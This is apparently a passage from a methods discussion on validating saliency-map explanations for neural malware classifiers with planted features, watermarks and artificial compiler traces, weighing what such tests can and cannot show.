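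A planted feature may be much easier for a saliency map to mark than anything a network would find in real malware. It occupies a known block, often has sharp edges, and predicts the label almost perfectly. The evidence in real malware may consist of weak clues spread throughout the file. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP marked large watermarks better than small ones, although the small ones are the kind of hidden shortcut a user would most need help finding.

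Success with a planted feature is therefore weaker evidence than failure. Yang and Kim say of their own test that a method that fails an easy case will probably fail a harder one, but that passing doesn't guarantee it will work on natural images. An experimenter can make the test more demanding by using smaller blocks, blending them into neighbouring sections, or dividing one function among several places. The control networks should then show how quickly the map stops highlighting the planted feature as it becomes less conspicuous.

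Real build changes are also hard to isolate. A different compiler may change the harmful function's instructions, the order of the sections and the file's length all at once. Inserting an artificial trace avoids this, but the result may not apply to real compilers. A sensible experiment would start with the artificial trace, then rebuild the same programs with two real compilers and record how many bytes change inside and outside the function. If most of the function's bytes change, the reversed test can no longer cleanly show whether the network learned the function or the trace, because a network that had learned the function's exact bytes would fail it too.

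The stand-in function has a similar problem. A network that learns to recognise an encryption loop has learned something about what the program does, but legitimate backup and messaging programs also encrypt data. A more specific test for harm would need benign files that contain encryption code serving an ordinary purpose. The difference between malicious and benign files might then lie in how several functions work together, in which case no single block of the image would contain the answer.
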